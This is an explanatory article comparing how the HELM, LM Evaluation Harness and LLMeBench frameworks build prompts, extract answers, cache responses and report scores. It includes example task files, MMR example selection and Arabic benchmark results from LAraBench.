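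Automatic typos may also be too easy a test. For two scenarios, HELM used questions that people had rewritten so that the correct answer changed. On film reviews, GLM-130B lost only 1.7 points to the automatic changes but almost 9 to the human rewrites.

### Sending requests and inspecting replies

The original evaluation sent about 17.4 million requests to 30 models. The commercial models cost $38,001 to run, and the open ones used about 19,500 hours of GPU time. HELM has a client for each provider, a piece of code that translates a standard request into the provider's format, so models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available through one interface, as Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* explains. Users put their access keys in a single credentials file. They can check a new scenario without paying for a real model by using a dummy model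 that repeats the last word of the prompt.

HELM's code has also included a proxy server, which gives a group of researchers one shared entry point to many models. A cache stores responses so that HELM can reuse them for identical requests. If a run crashes halfway, the user doesn't have to pay for the first half again. But a cached response shows only what the model answered the first time, so the user has to bypass the cache to find out whether the model behind the same name has changed.

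A common interface can't supply information that a provider doesn't return. HELM needs text and, for some scenarios, log probabilities. It couldn't get usable probabilities from five models, including GLM-130B, so it had no HellaSwag scores for them. GLM-130B's own developers had computed such probabilities for BIG-bench, so the problem was presumably the connection, not the model. Models from AI21 Labs returned wrong probabilities at temperature 0, and HELM's developers left out the results that depended on them. Commercial models could also change during the evaluation. The developers recorded the time of each query and assumed that no model had changed.

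HELM can also be run through a wrapper, such as NVIDIA's, which passes the number of questions, the number of example sets and the degree of parallelism to `helm-run`. Anyone who reports a HELM score from such a wrapper needs to report its settings as well.

After a run, `helm-summarize` combines the results and `helm-server` displays them in a web browser, with leaderboards and a searchable list of predictions. The public HELM website has a similar view. A reader who doubts a score of 8.5% can open individual questions to see whether the model answered wrongly or, for instance, used a format that the metric didn't recognize.

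### Maintenance mode since June 2026

HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain it when they have time, and the code and leaderboards remain online. HELM will get no new features. Contributors may still add notable models and benchmarks to the software, but no new evaluations will be added to the official leaderboards.

The frozen HELM leaderboards cover only models that Stanford tested up to mid-2026, so the top model on a leaderboard may be well behind the best model available. To compare a newer model with the old scores, users have to run it themselves. Stanford CRFM's procedure is to download the file with that leaderboard's run entries, put in the new model's name and keep the other settings. The comparison also depends on the software version, since a later change to a run specification function could alter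 the prompt even if the run entry's other settings stay the same.

Rerunning the old models will get harder. Stanford CRFM expects the core software to work for a long time, but warns that providers may change their interfaces or retire models, and advises users to test everything before relying on it. Anyone with the weights can rerun an open model, but for a retired commercial model, researchers will have only the saved files. Stanford NLP hosts a folder of results from the first release, including run specifications, apparently for the experiment on the number of examples. If the individual responses also survive, researchers can check the prompts and score the answers again, but they cannot test the retired model with a different prompt.

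## LM Evaluation Harness: default templates that users can change

HELM's developers chose both the benchmarks and the way to run them. The LM Evaluation Harness lets users choose the benchmark, but its developers, Biderman and colleagues, call themselves "opinionated" about how to run it. Every task in the library has a default prompt, number of examples and scoring method. Users can change all of these, but many probably keep the defaults. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, also built its Open LLM Leaderboard on the harness. Many published scores therefore depend on the defaults the developers picked.

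### Whose procedure becomes the default

The developers go through four rules in order:

1. If people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, use it.
2. If there is a clear official implementation, use that.
3. If people who evaluate language models widely agree on a procedure, use theirs.
4. If several implementations are common, choose the one the developers prefer, giving priority to those in papers by people who train models.

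For its default templates, LM Evaluation Harness gives the prompt format that major labs use priority over the one in the benchmark's official script. If the official script used a cloze prompt but every major lab used a prompt with lettered answer options, the harness would use the lettered options.

Biderman and colleagues give four reasons for putting model trainers first. Two are that people who train models are harder to persuade than people who evaluate them, and that many users will copy the big labs whatever the harness does. Both are good reasons to expect a default to catch on, but they are irrelevant to whether the prompt is a good test.

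Another reason is that many labs don't let outsiders run the models described in their reports, so anyone who wants to compare a new model with those results has to copy the lab's procedure. This is a strong argument, but only if the procedure is known. Biderman and colleagues believe that the Mistral and Llama developers used a lettered prompt for their published ARC scores, but they found no documentation of it and inferred it by trying several prompts to see which gave matching scores.

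The remaining reason is that labs get to use new models first and tend to know the most productive ways of testing them. That is plausible, but labs also have a motive to choose prompts that make their models look good. Biderman and colleagues make this point themselves, in a passage that describes evaluations as "advertisements". Agreement among competitors offers some protection, since a prompt that favors one lab's model may not favor another's, but it protects older models less. EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B does badly with lettered prompts and much better with cloze prompts. Biderman and colleagues think that if lettered prompts had been standard from the start, they might have concluded that their training data was worthless.

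The project's own page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (Gao, Tow and colleagues, 2024), gives a more modest justification. The developers discourage people from comparing scores across papers but expect them to do it anyway, and they say that following common practice reduces the harm. Early on, they favored the GPT-3 paper's procedures for a similar reason, since they had built the harness to compare models with GPT-3. They also describe the four rules as guidelines that they can overrule. On this account, a default is the prompt most likely to produce scores that match other people's, and a user who wants the best test of some ability may need a different one.

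People can also train models to fit a well-known default format. According to Biderman and colleagues, some people fine-tuned their models to match the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including the separators used in particular versions of the harness.

### From a task file to a prompt

Each task has a configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. The file below is for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. It is adapted from an example in LM Evaluation Harness's *Your First Task*.

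```
task: boolq_demo
dataset_path: super_glue
dataset_name: boolq
fewshot_split: train
num_fewshot: 1
test_split: validation
output_type: multiple_choice
description: "Answer each question with yes or no.\n\n"
doc_to_choice: ["no", "yes"]
doc_to_target: label
doc_to_text: "Passage: {{passage}}\nQuestion: {{question}}?\nAnswer:"
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The double braces are slots and `\n` is a line break. With invented passages, the file produces this prompt:

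```
Answer each question with yes or no.

Passage: The cello has four strings, which players bow or pluck.
Question: does a cello have six strings?
Answer: no

Passage: A tomato grows from the flower of the plant and holds its seeds.
Question: is a tomato a fruit in the botanical sense?
Answer:
```

The description appears once, at the top. `doc_to_text` is the template for each question. `doc_to_choice` lists the possible answers, and `doc_to_target` names the field that holds the correct one. In that field, 0 means the first answer in the list ("no") and 1 means the second.

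By default, the harness adds two parts of the prompt that don't appear in the file. It puts a space, called the target delimiter, between "Answer:" and the answer, and a blank line between examples. The tutorial warns against ending the template with a space, because the answer would then have two spaces before it. The extra space is easy to overlook, but it changes the tokens that the model receives.

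The harness then makes two log-likelihood requests, one for the continuation " no" and one for " yes". Each returns a log probability and a true-or-false value indicating whether the model would have produced that continuation by always choosing the most probable next token. The harness takes the continuation with the higher log probability as the model's answer.

For multiple-choice tasks, the harness reports both "acc" and "acc_norm" by default. The two can differ even when the choices are "yes" and "no", since "yes" is one character longer.

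The output type is worth stating explicitly, because the harness's *Task Configuration Reference* gives free generation as the default. The tutorial's BoolQ file leaves it out. The default number of few-shot examples is zero. Task authors who want examples can have the harness draw them at random, take the first few from the dataset, or use a fixed list in the task file.

A configuration file can also import another file. The tutorial's configuration for MMLU's anatomy questions has only three lines, one of which imports a shared template. Sharing the template keeps prompts consistent across subjects, but an edit to it changes the prompt for every subject that imports it. If a layout is too complicated for a template, the file can call a Python function.

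Users can add `--write_out` to a run to print the first few actual prompts. This is a quick check before a long evaluation, especially after editing a template.

### Importing templates from PromptSource

A task file can import its prompt from PromptSource, a public collection of prompt templates that Bach and colleagues described in 2022. For example, the line `use_prompt: "promptsource:GPT-3 Style"` imports the "GPT-3 Style" template, which replaces the file's own `doc_to_text`, `doc_to_target` and `doc_to_choice`.

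The feature comes from the BigScience project, whose members made their own version of the harness to run a task under many prompts and look at the distribution of scores. Most of the project's papers reported these distributions. EleutherAI later added the feature to the main library.

Results from an imported template are harder to reproduce because the template's wording can change while the task file stays the same. BigScience asked users of its version of the harness to report the PromptSource version with their results, since its own task versioning was incomplete. The same precaution makes sense in the main library, where a task's version number doesn't reflect edits made in another package.

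### What the version number leaves out

Authors are supposed to raise a task's version number after any breaking change and describe the change in the task's README file. Biderman and colleagues write that naming the task and the library version has become a de facto standard for reporting results. Both the task version and the library version are necessary because the library's code also shapes the prompt.

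In version 0.4.6, EleutherAI changed the delimiters that LM Evaluation Harness uses with chat templates. EleutherAI lists this as a backward-incompatible change that particularly affects multiple-choice tasks. The change affects many tasks at once, whatever their own files contain.

Other changes are bug fixes. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, the notes for version 0.4.10, report that some custom few-shot settings had not reached the examples in the prompt. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, the notes for version 0.4.12 of May 11, 2026, list several errors in individual tasks:

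- In RACE, a reading-comprehension test, the template kept a marker for the blank and dropped the body of the question, presumably in fill-in-the-blank items.
- In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the code removed text in square brackets from the answers. An option such as the rate law k[A][B] might have reached the model as plain k.
- Some BIG-bench tasks mix questions that have answer options with questions that don't, and the multiple-choice version crashed on them. The fix leaves out the questions without options.

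After the first two fixes, the same task name refers to a different prompt. After the third, the harness no longer crashes, but it runs fewer questions than the original BIG-bench task contains. The notes give no figures for how much any of these fixes changed scores. Someone comparing a new GPQA result with one from early 2026 should rerun the old model if possible.

### Four formats for the same questions

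LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* describes the ready-made formats mentioned in the first section as entirely new in version 0.5. By May 2026 EleutherAI had released a developer preview of that version, which users have to request by its exact number, `0.5.0.dev1`, and some details could still change. In the stable version from the end of August 2026, 0.4.13, users write these layouts by hand as templates.

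With the preview, a task's author gives the names of the dataset fields that contain the question, the options and the answer, and adds a line such as `formats: mcqa`. The harness builds the template from these. Users can also switch formats when they start a run, without editing any file:

```
lm-eval run --model hf --model_args pretrained=gpt2
            --tasks arc_easy@cloze
```

The LM Evaluation Harness documentation lists four built-in formats:

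| Format | Options in the prompt | Output type | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mcqa` | yes, with letters | `multiple_choice` | probabilities of the letters |
| `cloze` | no | `multiple_choice` | probabilities of the options' full text |
| `generate` | yes, with letters | `generate_until` | a letter in the model's reply |
| `cot` | no | `generate_until` | free text at the end of the model's reasoning |

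The first three correspond to the three Mars prompts in the first section. The `cot` format, short for chain of thought, would turn the same question into something like this (loosely adapted):

```
Work through this problem step by step.
Problem: What gives the surface of Mars its red color?
Finish with the words "The final answer is" and your answer.
```

This prompt leaves out the options, so the question is no longer multiple choice. Random guessing scores about 25% with four lettered options, but close to zero here. "Hematite dust" would be a reasonable answer, but a simple string comparison would mark it wrong because it doesn't match "iron oxide in the soil". The format suits arithmetic problems, which have one short answer, much better than it suits ARC.

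Switching formats also changes the scorer, the code that turns raw responses into a result. A scorer extracts the answer, compares it with the reference, combines repeated attempts at the same question and averages over questions. In the formula for $S(M)$, going from `@mcqa` to `@generate` replaces both the template $P$ and the metric $J$. If a model's score then drops ten points, either change could be the cause, and comparing the two scores is not enough to tell which.

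Users can override parts of a format, including the instruction, the word "Question:", the final "Answer:" and the labels, which can be numbers or Roman numerals instead of letters. Two people can therefore both report `mcqa` and have used different prompts, so a score needs to be reported with its format and any changes the user made to it.

The harness's documented `mcqa` prompt also lacks the space that OLMES puts before each answer letter to keep the tokens consistent.

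Leaving out the format's name is also risky because a task file can define several formats, and the harness uses the first one if the user doesn't choose. Putting a different format first would therefore change which one users get when they give only the task name.

Easy switching helps evaluators check whether a result depends on the format, but it also lets them run all four formats and publish only the highest score. Readers can't tell which they did unless the evaluators report every format they tried or say which one they had chosen beforehand.

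### Prompts for chat models

In 2024, the developers of LLMeBench objected that the harness did not apply chat templates. The harness now has an option, `--apply_chat_template`, that applies the template supplied with the model. This option is off by default, so the objection still holds for default runs, in which chat models receive plain text.

The code in LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points* displays a warning if the user's model settings contain the letters "inst" or "chat" and no template is in use. The warning appears for a name like Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but not for gemma-4-31B-it, a Google chat model in an example command on the harness's project page.

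LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates* explains that turning the option on makes the target delimiter empty, because the template already has a marker between the question and the reply. The model's expected continuation is then "B" rather than a space followed by "B".

The harness also presents the few-shot examples as a conversation, with each question as a message from the user and each answer as an earlier reply from the model. After five single-letter replies, the model is quite likely to give another. Users can instead put the examples and the final question into one user message with `--fewshot_as_multiturn false`. In Python, the main function, `simple_evaluate`, defaults to a conversation, while the lower-level `evaluate` defaults to a single message.

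This conversion can go wrong in individual tasks. Until version 0.4.12, the few-shot prompts for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, included all the questions and answers but put some of the answers in the user's messages instead of the model's replies.

Users can add a system instruction, a general message at the start of the conversation, with `--system_instruction`. A task's author can also set a generation prefix, such as "The answer is: ". With a chat template, the harness places the prefix at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Without one, the prefix goes at the end of the prompt. The prefix makes the answer easy to extract, but it probably also discourages the model from reasoning first, which could lower its score on difficult questions.

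Reasoning models need further adjustments. Since July 2025, users have been able to specify the marker that ends the model's reasoning, so that the harness can remove everything before it and score only the answer. Version 0.4.12 requires this marker when a user turns on a model's thinking mode. It also blocks the use of thinking mode with log-likelihood scoring, which gives the model no chance to think before it answers. Sutawika and colleagues say this combination used to fail silently.

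Stop sequences caused a related problem. The tutorial's file for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ends the reply at the first blank line. This suits a model that answers in one short paragraph, but a reasoning model may produce a blank line long before it reaches an answer. As of version 0.4.12, the harness no longer passes a task's stop sequences to reasoning models that run on vLLM, a program for running models quickly.

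### Backends and request types

Whatever the template, the harness turns each question into one or more requests of three types. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes them:

- `loglikelihood` returns the log probability of a given continuation. Multiple-choice tasks make one such request per option.
- `loglikelihood_rolling` returns the log probability of an entire text, which is useful for measuring how well a model predicts, say, Wikipedia articles.
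- `generate_until` returns new text, up to a stop sequence.

A backend is the code that carries out these requests on a particular system. Since version 0.4.10, the basic installation has included no backends, so users add the ones they need. Backends for running models on the user's own hardware include Hugging Face's transformers library, vLLM and SGLang. Version 0.4.12 added four more backends, including LiteLLM, which gives access to over 100 commercial providers.

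Some backends support only some types of request. The backends for OpenAI's chat interface, Anthropic and LiteLLM can only generate text, because they return no token probabilities. A raw backend for ONNX Runtime, a system for deploying models, supports only log-likelihoods. The backend can therefore limit which formats a user can choose. To compare a model behind a chat interface with an open model, the user has to run both with generated answers, even if the task's default is log-likelihood scoring.

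The same open model can also give different outputs on different backends. The developers say this happens occasionally with vLLM. They treat the Hugging Face backend as the reference and supply a script for checking vLLM's results against it. When two models' scores differ by only a fraction of a point, it is safer to compare them on the same backend.

### Batches, parallel requests and caches

The harness can process several prompts in a batch, though the default batch size is 1. With `--batch_size auto`, the harness looks for the largest batch that fits in the graphics card's memory, and with `auto:4` it repeats the search four times during the run. Repeating the search helps when some questions are much longer than others, since a batch size that suits the longest questions wastes capacity on short ones.

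In July 2024, EleutherAI rewrote the harness's code for querying models through an API. The code now supports batched requests and asynchronous ones, which the harness can send while it waits for replies to earlier requests. Users set the number of simultaneous requests, the number of retries after a failure and the time limit for each request. An example in the LM Evaluation Harness documentation allows ten simultaneous requests to a server on the user's own machine.

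LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference* lists two cache options, `--use_cache` for the model's responses and `--cache_requests` for finished prompts. The response cache, much like HELM's, keeps a user from paying for the same responses twice after a crash. The prompt cache only saves the time it takes to build the prompts. Refreshing the prompt cache after editing a template avoids the risk of sending the old version.

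If an API returns an empty response and the harness caches it, a later run could reuse it instead of querying the API again, and the model would lose a point because of a network problem. Two changes in version 0.4.12 deal with empty responses, one of which stops the asynchronous code from caching them.

### Saved outputs and default standard errors

On the command line, `--log_samples` saves every input and output. Python users get this data by default. The results also include the random seeds, generation settings, tokenizer information and an identifier for the exact code version. Other people can use the saved samples in the same way as HELM's run folder. The `--predict_only` option collects the replies and leaves the scoring for later.

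For many metrics, including accuracy, the harness prints a standard error next to the score without the user having to ask. It can estimate this by bootstrapping. From the $n$ results of a run, the method draws $n$ at random, with some repeated and others left out, and calculates the average. It does this $B$ times, and the standard error is the spread of the averages:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(S_b-\bar S\right)^2}$$

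Here $S_b$ is the score from the $b$-th draw and $\bar S$ is the mean of all $B$ scores. $B$ defaults to 100,000.

HumanEval, a coding test, has only 164 problems. A model that solves 131 of them scores 79.9%, with a standard error of about 3.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus six points, so another model that scores 82% is not clearly better. Because both models attempted the same problems, users can compare them more precisely by counting, in the saved samples, the problems that only one of them solved.

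This standard error estimates only how much the score might change with a different set of similar test questions. It doesn't measure how much the score varies because a model gives different replies to the same prompt. To see that variation, users have to repeat the run, or set `repeats` above 1 for a generative task and examine the separate attempts. Biderman and colleagues reproduce a plot of GPQA scores for OpenAI and Anthropic models in which the ranking looks clear after one run but much less clear with confidence intervals from ten runs.

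The standard error also does not account for the choice of prompt. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy with the cloze format and 26.5% with the lettered format, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

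## LLMeBench: prompts written as code for each experiment

LLMeBench ties each prompt to a single experiment, which combines one dataset, one model and one metric. The LM Evaluation Harness instead ties a prompt to a task and gives it to every model unless the user changes something. In LLMeBench, the researcher writes the prompt as a short Python function and adds a second function that finds the answer in the model's reply. Dalvi and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to add their own data, tasks and models, including data on a private server, without first converting everything to a fixed format.

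### Four modules

The framework has four kinds of module:

- A dataset module loads the data and returns each item as a set of named fields, with at least an "input" and a "label".
- A model provider sends a prompt to a model and pulls a short version of the reply out of the raw response. By default, it sets the temperature to 0.
- An evaluation module takes the list of predicted labels and the list of correct ones, and computes the metric.
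- An asset names the other three and contains the two functions for the prompt and the answer.

LLMeBench passes each item's input to the asset, which builds the prompt. The model provider sends the prompt, and the asset then extracts the answer from the reply. After all the items are processed, the evaluation module computes the score.

LLMeBench's standard interface for model providers has a method for sending a prompt but none for getting the probability of a given answer, while BIG-bench and the harness have both. LLMeBench is therefore built around scoring generated text, which makes the extraction step important in almost every experiment.

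### An asset file

The asset below follows the skeleton in the LLMeBench paper. The dataset of product reviews is invented, and for simplicity the code treats the model's response as plain text.

```
import re

def config():
    return {
        "dataset": ReviewDataset,    "dataset_args": {},
        "task": ClassificationTask,  "task_args": {},
        "model": OpenAIModel,        "model_args": {},
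        "general_args": {},
    }

def prompt(input_sample):
    return ("Is this review positive, negative or neutral?\n"
            f"Review: {input_sample}\n"
            "Label:")

def post_process(response):
    found = re.findall("positive|negative|neutral", response.lower())
    return found[0] if found else None
```

`config` selects the three other modules and passes settings to them. `prompt` receives one review and returns the finished text. `post_process` returns the first label that appears in the reply, or nothing if the reply contains no label.

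If a model replies, "Not positive at all, so negative," the function returns "positive", and a correct answer counts as wrong. The researcher can fix this by taking the last label instead of the first, with `found[-1]`. But another model might reply, "Negative. The buyer found nothing positive," which the new rule would misread as "positive" although the original rule reads it correctly. Since each model can have its own asset, each can have the rule that suits it.

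In terms of the formula for $S(M)$, both the template and the extraction part of the metric can now depend on the model:

$$S(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_M\big(y_i,\;M(P_M(x_i))\big)$$

Dalvi and colleagues have a good reason to consider separate post-processing necessary, since the form of a reply depends on both the model and the prompt. If a model gives 50 of 1,000 labels in Arabic instead of English, and all 50 are correct, a rule that matches only the English words lowers its accuracy by five percentage points, even though the language of the labels has little to do with judging reviews.

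The disadvantage of this design is that it doesn't ensure that two assets are alike. A researcher who wants to compare two models has to check that the prompts match, and that any differences in the extraction rules only correct for differences in format. People usually write extraction rules after looking at some replies, so the model whose replies they study longest will probably lose the fewest points to formatting. If they study replies to the test items, they are also to some extent fitting the rules to the test.

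Corrections are also harder to apply across tasks than in the harness, where several tasks can import one template. A researcher who finds a mistake in one asset may have to check many others for it. An early version of the project page from QCRI, the institute behind LLMeBench, lists 200 ready-made assets. By February 2025, Dalvi and colleagues counted about 800, covering 34 tasks, 80 datasets and 16 languages.

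### Running an asset

This command runs an asset that guesses at random on ArSAS, a set of Arabic tweets with sentiment labels:

```
python -m llmebench --filter 'sentiment/ArSAS_Random*' assets/ results/
```

The random "model" gives a lower bound for judging real models. An asterisk in the `--filter` pattern matches any ending, so one command can run several assets. Without `--filter`, LLMeBench runs every asset in the folder.

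For a quick trial, `--limit 100` runs only the first 100 items. If the data file is sorted by label, those might all be positive reviews, so a limited run is useful for little more than checking that the code works.

The option `--n_shots 3` sets the number of few-shot examples to three, and LLMeBench then runs only assets written for few-shot prompts. Zero-shot and few-shot prompts are therefore separate pieces of code, and their instructions can differ. If a model scores higher with the few-shot prompt, the improvement may come partly from different instructions and not only from the examples.

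### Choosing few-shot examples automatically

LLMeBench can choose different solved examples for each test question, whereas HELM puts the same ones before every question in a run. LLMeBench chooses them using maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998 for reordering documents. Ye, Iyer and colleagues applied MMR to few-shot prompts in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (2022), and LLMeBench follows their approach.

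The aim is to find examples that resemble the test item without all resembling each other. Let $x$ be the test item, $D$ the pool of solved examples and $T$ the examples chosen so far. The next example is

$$\arg\max_{d\in D\setminus T}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(x,d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{t\in T}\mathrm{sim}(d,t)\Big]$$

The first term rewards similarity to the test item, and the second penalizes similarity to the closest example already in the prompt. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. At $\lambda=1$ the penalty disappears, and the method takes the nearest neighbors.

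Suppose the test item is the review "The battery dies by noon." All the similarities below are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity to the test item | Similarity to A | Score for second place, λ = 0.5 | Score for second place, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The battery is flat by lunchtime. | 0.90 | – | chosen first | chosen first |
| B. The battery only lasts half a day. | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.05 | **0.49** |
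| C. The screen is bright and sharp. | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.10** | 0.40 |
| D. The parcel arrived on time. | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The method takes A first because it is the closest match and there is nothing to penalize yet. With $\lambda=0.5$, B scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.05 because it nearly repeats A. C scores 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10 and takes second place. With $\lambda=0.8$, the penalty is weaker and B takes second place instead.

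The model under test would receive a complaint and a compliment in the first case and two complaints in the second, even though the formula ignores the labels. HELM's procedure, by contrast, is designed to include examples of the most common answers.

LLMeBench uses the maximal marginal relevance (MMR) code from LangChain, a library for building applications with language models. LangChain's *Select by maximal marginal relevance (MMR)* demonstrates MMR on a small antonym task with the test word "worried". Choosing by similarity alone gives the example pairs happy/sad and sunny/gloomy. MMR keeps happy/sad but replaces sunny/gloomy with windy/calm.

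By default, LangChain's *MaxMarginalRelevanceExampleSelector* fetches the 20 examples most similar to the test item and applies MMR only to those. In a large pool, those 20 could all be complaints about batteries, leaving MMR little variety to choose from. Neither the LLMeBench paper nor the README gives the framework's value of $\lambda$.

### What the choice of examples depends on

LLMeBench measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A separate multilingual model produces the embeddings, and users can replace it. LLMeBench selects the examples while loading the data, before sending any requests.

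The choice therefore depends on the test item, the pool, the embedding model and $\lambda$, but not on the model under test. Two models run with the same settings see the same three examples before the same question, which makes their results easier to compare. But if a user changes the embedding model between two runs, the models may see different examples even though both runs count as "3-shot".

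The choice of examples could also depend on the model being tested. Ye and colleagues tried measuring similarity by the probability that a language model would produce the test question after a given example. Computing this with each tested model would give each one its own examples. They found the method resource-intensive, and for one of their three models they used similarities computed with another.

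A 3-shot score from LLMeBench also measures something different from a 3-shot score with fixed examples. It measures how well a model does when a separate step searches a pool of labeled data for relevant examples. This setup is realistic for a company with thousands of labeled customer messages, but not for a user who has only three examples.

Ye and colleagues found modest gains from MMR. On GSM8K, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 got 64.6% of the problems right with random examples, 66.7% with the nearest neighbors and 68.2% with MMR. Values of $\lambda$ around 0.5 or 0.6 worked best. At $\lambda=0$, which ignores relevance after the first pick, accuracy on one pool was 63.5%.

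These results may not carry over to LLMeBench. The experiments used English reasoning tasks and eight examples with written-out explanations, and Ye and colleagues warn that the effect in other languages, dialects or social media text is unknown. LLMeBench's largest early application was in Arabic and included many dialects and tweets. LLMeBench also measures similarity differently. Ye and colleagues tried embeddings from a small language model but left them out of the MMR experiments because they did worse than the other two measures. LLMeBench's embedding model is designed for comparing sentences and may well do better.

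*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers explain how they selected few-shot examples and document any code that assembles prompts from changing inputs. For an LLMeBench score, this would mean publishing the asset and reporting the pool, the embedding model, the number of examples and $\lambda$.

### A saved file for every item

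LLMeBench writes a separate file for each item, containing the input, the full prompt, the full response and the extracted answer. As with HELM and the harness, users can resume an interrupted run without paying for the same responses twice. If they edit `post_process`, LLMeBench can apply the new rule to the saved responses.

If a user edits a prompt, LLMeBench may score saved replies to the old version. Dalvi and colleagues say that an item with a saved response doesn't trigger a new request, and they mention no check for whether the prompt has changed. Saving the new prompt as a separate asset avoids the problem, since each asset has its own results folder. The other option, `--ignore_cache`, also stops LLMeBench from saving the new responses for later use.

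When a request fails, for instance because of a timeout or a provider's rate limit, LLMeBench waits and tries again, and users can configure this behavior. Dalvi and colleagues explain in the README that items that never get a successful response go into a file called `summary_failed.jsonl`, along with the reason. The file with the final score also gives the number of processed and failed items. Failed requests can distort a score, so this number is worth checking before comparing two models.

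### Local models through FastChat

LLMeBench can only reach models through an API. To test an open model on their own hardware, users first run it as a local server, for example with the open-source program FastChat. They start three processes:

1. A controller keeps track of the models that are running.
2. A worker loads a model onto the graphics card and produces the replies. It can use vLLM to process prompts in batches.
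3. An API server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API.

The user then gives LLMeBench the server's local address, and the rest of the experiment works as it would with a commercial model.

FastChat also adds the chat template, which is how the developers addressed the problem of sending plain text to chat models. Part of the prompt therefore comes from outside the asset. Reproducing a result exactly may require the same version of FastChat, since correcting a template there would change the model's input even if LLMeBench stayed the same.

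Dalvi and colleagues mention two other limitations. The whole dataset has to fit in memory, and the framework doesn't support cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into several parts and test on each in turn.

### LAraBench, an Arabic benchmark from 2023 and 2024

*LAraBench* (Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues, 2024) tested language and speech models on 33 Arabic tasks with 61 datasets, running more than 330 sets of experiments on about 296,000 data points and 46 hours of speech. The text models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the open multilingual model BLOOMZ, and the Arabic-focused Jais, which was tested on a smaller selection. These models are all several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

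They compared the models with the best specialized system for each task, some of which team members had built. Without examples, the average scores across 31 test setups were 0.429 for BLOOMZ, 0.535 for GPT-3.5 and 0.641 for GPT-4. With three examples, GPT-4 averaged 0.675, while the specialized systems averaged 0.700. These averages combine different metrics, such as accuracy and F1, so they are only a rough summary.

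The results for individual tasks vary much more:

| Task and dataset | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, three examples | Best specialized system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into stems and affixes (WikiNews) | 0.252 | 0.927 | 0.990 |
| Tagging parts of speech (WikiNews) | 0.479 | 0.367 | 0.953 |
| Detecting offensive language (OffensEval 2020) | 0.623 | 0.874 | 0.905 |
| Sorting news posts by topic (ASND) | 0.667 | 0.594 | 0.770 |
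| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.713 |

GPT-4 scored below the random baseline of 0.272 on word splitting when given no examples, but close to the specialized system when given three. The examples probably showed the model which conventions to follow rather than teaching it Arabic morphology. With the first version of this prompt, the model had cut words into pieces much as a tokenizer does, so Abdelali and colleagues had to rewrite the instruction.

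Abdelali and colleagues tried several prompts for each task and stopped when one worked reasonably well, rather than searching for the best one. They were guided by PromptSource and by the format that Microsoft's Azure recommends for OpenAI models, which may have favored those models. BLOOMZ failed to produce usable output on word splitting and several similar tasks, and they suggest it may not have understood them. A prompt written for BLOOMZ might have done better, though they don't report trying one.

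The language of the instruction also affected scores. The researchers wrote most instructions in English because early trials had favored it. When they later tested GPT-4 with Arabic instructions on seven datasets, the average score was slightly higher than with English, at 0.664 against 0.656. Arabic did better on three datasets and worse on four. On news topics, Arabic instructions raised the score from 0.667 to 0.739, while adding three solved examples to the prompt had lowered it.

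GPT-4's average on the same seven datasets rose with the number of examples, from 0.656 with none to 0.688 with three, 0.700 with five and 0.721 with ten. All of these few-shot runs used MMR to select examples, and there is no run with random examples for comparison, so we can't tell how much the selection method contributed.

Extracting answers from the model's output took considerable work. For part-of-speech tags, Abdelali and colleagues had to treat "preposition", "P", "PRP" and an Arabic word as the same answer. When labeling names of people and places, the model sometimes returned PER-B where the reference had B-PER. In other cases, it replied that it couldn't handle Arabic, or Azure's content filter blocked the request. The team dealt with such problems partly by adding rules and partly by filtering the test data.

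The survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) describes LAraBench as a pioneer of systematic testing in Arabic. Many newer Arabic tests are now available. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites LAraBench alongside later projects such as BALSAM and DialectalArabicMMLU.

LLMeBench expanded beyond the original Arabic project. The developers added support for images in July 2024 and released version 1.1.0 in January 2025. In February 2025, they added tests with spoken questions and datasets of hateful and propagandistic memes. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded the most recent change to the code on June 20, 2025. Its copy of the project dates from the same day, so there may have been later changes.

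### Checking published comparisons of the frameworks

Papers that introduce or use an evaluation framework often include a short comparison with others. The comparisons in Sadjoli and colleagues' paper on prompt optimization and in the 2024 LLMeBench paper are easy to check against the documentation of the four frameworks.

| Claim | Made by | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench has no built-in templates | Sadjoli and colleagues | Partly. It has no general template, but tasks come with prompt text. |
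| The LM Evaluation Harness has no built-in templates | Sadjoli and colleagues | No. Every task has a default prompt. |
| HELM lets users define and save templates | Sadjoli and colleagues | Yes. |
| LLMeBench creates prompt variations automatically | Sadjoli and colleagues | The paper and README don't support this. |
| The harness runs only Hugging Face models | Dalvi and colleagues | No, and it was probably wrong in 2024 too. |
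| The harness doesn't use chat templates | Dalvi and colleagues | It held once. They are now optional and off by default. |
| Caching of the kind LLMeBench has is rare | Dalvi and colleagues | Not today. HELM and the harness both save responses for reuse. |

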